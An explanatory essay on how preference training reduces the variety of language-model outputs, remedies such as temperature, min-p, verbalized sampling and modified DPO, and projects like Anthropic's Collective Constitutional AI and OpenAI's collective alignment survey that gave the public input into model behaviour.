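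The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, which produced answers that appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver (some offered several metaphors). Rarer images included a candle and a glacier. In the original answers they examined, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% weaving. Those answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and a few others, which is hardly more varied than two groups. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

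Neither team had a human sample, so their results don't show whether models compare time to a river more often than people, who have done so since Heraclitus. *Artificial Hivemind* also doesn't compare models before and after feedback training, so it can't show that raters caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Models may resemble one another because they learned from the same web pages, or because one company trained its models on another's outputs, as Olmo's developer did with answers from several GPT models.

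The study by Jiang and colleagues does offer one clue about feedback, from 31,250 human judgements in which 25 people rated each answer or compared each pair. Reward models' scores tracked people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or liked the answers about equally. Part of that drop is inevitable, because close ratings leave less difference to track. The drop still matters for variety, because strong optimisation magnifies even a small gap in score between two answers that people like equally.

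### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also systematically prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report finding this tendency, which they call typicality bias, in existing preference datasets, and argue that it plays a central part in mode collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the preference holds even between equally correct responses, so a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would still score conventional text higher.

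Strong optimisation magnifies the effect of raters' taste for the familiar, just as it magnifies a bias inherited from the base model. In an invented example, two jokes are equally funny, but the base model tells one three times as often as the other. Raters' taste for the familiar adds half the logarithm of a joke's base probability to its score. The 3-to-1 ratio becomes about 5 to 1 at an optimisation strength of β = 1 and 47 to 1 at β = 5. The ratio grows because the base model already tells the common joke more often and raters then reward it for being familiar.

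It is debatable whether raters' preference for familiar text is a bias. Familiar text is easy to read, and a rater who likes it is reporting a real preference. But raters judge outputs one or two at a time, so their ratings don't capture variety across many outputs. A rater can be right to prefer a common joke in every comparison and still be bored by a model that tells only that joke.

### Does the loss grow with each round?

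Repeated retraining should make the loss of variety worse, since each round starts from the previous round's narrower model. *DIVE* (2025), which proposes a way to train models repeatedly on their own best answers, adds safeguards because this loss accumulates. There are few direct measurements, and the clearest round-by-round record comes from an unusual case.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a model that reads another model's internal activity and reconstructs the text behind it. Its developers applied DPO for up to six rounds, and the reconstructions improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The model repeated itself more and more within each answer, so the developers did not automatically use the model from the last round, but it did not drift towards one generic answer for every input. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because each input had one right answer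 and the test compared answers to different inputs, not several answers to the same one. Still, it shows that repeated preference training can damage one kind of variety while leaving another intact, so an owner that tracks a single measure could miss the damage.

### What it costs to get variety back

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities of the next token and so makes rare choices more common. In the example where the base model writes A and B equally often, a temperature of 10 would exactly undo strong optimisation if it acted on whole answers, turning the 98–2 split at β = 10 back into 60–40. But temperature acts on each token, so it also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 50,000 others. At a temperature of 2, the right token's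 probability falls to about 4%.

Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this by ignoring tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one. Jiang and colleagues combined it with a temperature of 2 and still found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this is weak evidence about other remedies, because human ratings collected by min-p's developers show no advantage in variety over ordinary sampling. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that, for any remedy, a rise in variety means little if many of the extra outputs are poor.

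Changing the prompt seems to work better. *Verbalized Sampling* describes a method of the same name, which asks the model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then draws one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but even a typical list of five contains different jokes. The method needs no retraining, and the Community Alignment researchers used a similar request to get replies with more diverse values. However, the model has to generate five answers to provide one, and the stated probabilities may not match anyone's preferences.

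Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised variety on most embedding measures. Among answers with a clear main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers did not measure quality, so some of the added variety may have come from answers that were harder to understand.

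These results cast doubt on the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that an owner can't restore lost variety at the point of use alone. They found that making Think answer without its usual written reasoning restored almost no variety and lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. This rules out that one remedy but doesn't show that prompting in general fails.

Owners can also change the training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method by Slocum and colleagues that splits the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one rewarding entropy and the other rewarding closeness to the base model. In the 60–40 example, if the base model writes A 10% of the time, halving the weight on closeness at β = 1 raises A's final share from 14% to 33%. The method is a compromise between the standard penalty and the version that made OPT write gibberish. According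 to the survey, it preserves variety without lowering overall quality.

Another approach changes which outputs the model learns from. Standard practice often contrasts the highest-scoring output in a pool with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead contrasts an unusual output that scores well enough with a common one that doesn't. The owner sets the threshold and chooses the measure of variety, and gives up some reward whenever the unusual output isn't the best one. *DIVE* draws more answers to each question and reuses answers from all earlier rounds, which takes more computing. Unlike the proportional rules and ensembles of reward models discussed earlier, both methods protect variety without regard to which opinions people hold.

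Adding variety can move a model further from what people would write, so an owner also needs a target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that additional fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to that of a chosen set of texts. For open-ended requests, the natural target would be a set of answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set through crowdsourcing, but left it out of their analysis because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

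## Can the public be given a formal say?

In the systems described so far, the owner chooses the raters, the voting rule, the filters and the reference data. A few projects have tried to let the public make some of those choices. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the two largest, each with about a thousand people, and each company kept the final decision.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Constitutional AI trains a model on judgements that a language model makes by applying written principles, so the public can influence training by choosing the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this in a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company didn't track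 it. They also turned away anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model could not report anything.

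An algorithm then sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants.) Each statement got a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group g that agreed with statement s:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 90% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.81. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 70% of the smaller group does, it scores 0.70, although overall support is almost the same. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The smaller group could therefore block any statement if more than about 28% of its members declined to support it.

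The researchers reworded the surviving statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained two models that differed only in their constitution. About half the concepts in the public version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On harmlessness, Anthropic's constitution came out 22 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result.)

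The public model's answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, as the participants' principles on impartiality would lead it to do. People may not want a model to hold the same opinions as they do, so a poll of the model's views is a poor test of whether it follows the public's wishes.

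Huang and colleagues built the model for research. The project's clearest effect on a product was that Anthropic added a principle from it, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution, which the company reported in the Claude 3 model card in March 2024. Participants had no power to require this or any other change.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it declined

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. All could read English. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts, favouring ones where the best answer was a matter of opinion. The participants didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour.

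To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. But GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so some of that agreement may come from its training and not from the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would help separate the two. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

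OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested edits, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff reviewed the edits, and participants never voted on them. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's ranking of authority.

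One accepted edit concerned political persuasion. The Spec had already allowed general persuasive political content, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI. OpenAI's October 2025 edition allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this applies whatever the topic, party or politician.

OwnYourAI and a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its earlier intentions but postponed it for further research and product work. The October edition of the Model Spec still restricted both.

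In these examples, public input clarified something the Spec already permitted, while proposals for larger changes to the model's behaviour failed. OpenAI reasonably argued in the political case that a participant who sees one persuasive letter to one neighbour can't judge the effect of a million such letters. But an owner could use the same argument to set aside almost any survey of individual answers.

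### From rankings to reasons

In January 2026 OpenAI released data on why participants preferred some answers to others. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked these participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and let them add their own. The full dataset has 986 prompts, each with about 15 criteria and 17 participants.

A model's answer earns points for each criterion it satisfies. The number of points is the criterion's average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 is therefore worth 10 points, the same as one that a single person writes and rates at 10. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and half give it −10, it is worth nothing, the same as if nobody cared, and the disagreement shows only in the full dataset.

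A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power dynamics. Under the short version, an answer should keep a neutral tone and mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study of 982 people, the answer that scored higher under either version won a little over 60% of comparisons. Hitzig and colleagues present the criteria as a way to study disagreement and don't commit OpenAI to training on them.

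The public still has no vote on changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs.

Outside these companies, the Swiss developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) wrote a charter of 11 principles for controversial topics, drawing on Swiss constitutional traditions. They surveyed residents to check that they agreed with it, then had a language model apply the charter when judging outputs for training. The public's role was closer to approving the charter than to writing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a review of the field, concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

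### Statements that a group can endorse

Polis can only select from statements that somebody has already written. Two newer methods use language models to write statements for the group.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select a draft. If one draft beats every other in head-to-head comparisons, the method selects it. Members criticise the selected draft, the system revises it, and they vote on the new versions.

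Across experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased, and their views often moved closer together after the discussion. The successful statements included dissenting points while keeping to the majority's position. The advantage over human mediators is modest, and fluent writing could explain part of it. The method also gives the drafting model some control over the agenda, since participants can only rank statements that it wrote. The experiments concerned public policy, and no owner had agreed to train a model on the results.

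Some groups have no common ground worth stating. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore select several statements that represent a population in proportion. With n people and k statements, each statement represents about n/k people. Write u(i, s) for how well person i thinks statement s captures their view, and w(i) for the statement that represents them. The method guarantees that there is no group S of at least n/k people, no alternative statement a, and no level θ for which

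$$u(i, a) \;\ge\; \theta \;>\; u(i, w(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view are entitled to have it represented. If some statement would satisfy all 20 to a given degree, at least one of them must already have a statement that satisfies them that well.

The procedure asks a language model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone else. To see why this works, suppose a group of 20 had a justified complaint at level θ. When the procedure assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so their preferred alternative had 20 ratings of at least θ. The statement the procedure chose must also have had at least 20 such ratings, so the first person rated it at least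 θ and can't have a complaint.

The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly, but a real model does both only approximately. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 American participants felt that the five statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

When 80 people hold one view and 20 hold another, group-aware consensus favours whatever both sides accept, which may be very little, while the proportional method gives the 20 a statement of their own. But an owner can't tell from five conflicting statements how one model should behave. The statements would be more useful for designing several default models, which OpenAI mentions as a possibility for future work.

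### Consultation without binding force

All the company projects leave the owner free to ignore the result. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. Coyne argues that a panel can have independent authority even if the owner sets it up and pays for it, since governments create agencies with power to act independently of them, and even to supervise them. An owner could do something similar by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passes a stated threshold, apart from a published list of exceptions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made such a promise in these projects.

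### How representative a thousand people can be

A random sample of about a thousand people would estimate a simple percentage to within about 3 points. The small number of people judging each statement is a bigger problem than the overall sample size. In Anthropic's project, the 275 surviving statements averaged at most about 139 votes each, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller opinion group. If 85% of those 49 agreed, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, which is enough to move many statements across the cut-off.

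The more serious gaps were in who could take part. Anthropic's sample left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, and OpenAI's left out everyone who couldn't read English. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes choosing raters by a lottery with demographic quotas, or reweighting an existing pool of raters to match the quotas. According to the paper, though, demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values and can miss important viewpoints.

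### Majorities and minority protections

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution involves majority rule, because principles that most participants choose also govern those who disagree. Group-aware consensus offers some protection, but only to groups that the algorithm identifies. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5% of participants, and all of its members reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they all fall within the smaller of the two opinion groups, they make up about 14% of it, and the statement passes with a score of 0.86. The score would be zero if the algorithm had put them in a third group of their own.

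The participants in Anthropic's project added a principle on disability that the company's own constitution lacked, so they did not neglect every minority. But that depended on the majority's goodwill. Most democracies protect basic rights by keeping them out of ordinary votes, and an owner could do the same. At present, the owner would also decide which rights to protect.

### Who interprets the principles?

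Even a principle with nearly unanimous support leaves a lot undecided. The public constitution required the model to be as unbiased and objective as possible. The resulting model explained at length that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the resulting model also declined more political questions than the other model. Both behaviours fit the principle, but participants never voted on where factual questions end and political ones begin. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

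In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare this freedom to the discretion of judges, since someone has to decide when principles conflict or don't settle a case. They developed measures of how human raters and models use that discretion, and applied them to publicly available safety datasets. They found that models trained on such data develop their own ways of interpreting and weighing the principles, which can differ from the raters' ways. In their view, this calls into question the purpose of having principles at all.

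That is slightly overstated, since changing the constitution did change the model in Anthropic's experiment. But a model whose general behaviour resembles its constitution may not follow each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models given constitutional training do so.

Criteria for individual prompts, like those in *CoVal*, leave less room for interpretation. But they cover only the prompts somebody chose to ask about, and a model must generalise from them to millions of others. Courts limit discretion by publishing reasoned decisions that later judges are expected to follow. An owner could similarly publish how it resolves hard cases and let a public panel review a sample.

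### Are preferences the right thing to collect?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether models should be aligned with preferences at all, even combined ones. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be ranked on a single scale. They would instead have the people a system affects negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, and align the system with those standards. For example, a tutor that supplies finished homework is failing at its job, even if every student prefers it.

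This objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's survey, where people ranked answers one prompt at a time, than to Anthropic's, where they voted on general standards of conduct. It is also weaker when people give reasons. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded trial in which 500 Americans were asked about divisive cases, such as a user asking for advice about abortion. The aim was to identify the moral intuitions that participants considered wisest and record them in a "moral graph" that could guide training.

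Collecting standards or values instead of preferences still requires a voting rule, because people disagree about what a good tutor does and about which of two values is wiser in a given case. Negotiation may settle some of these disagreements, as the Habermas Machine experiments suggest. For the rest, someone has to decide who counts as affected, how much agreement is enough, and what the model should do in the meantime.
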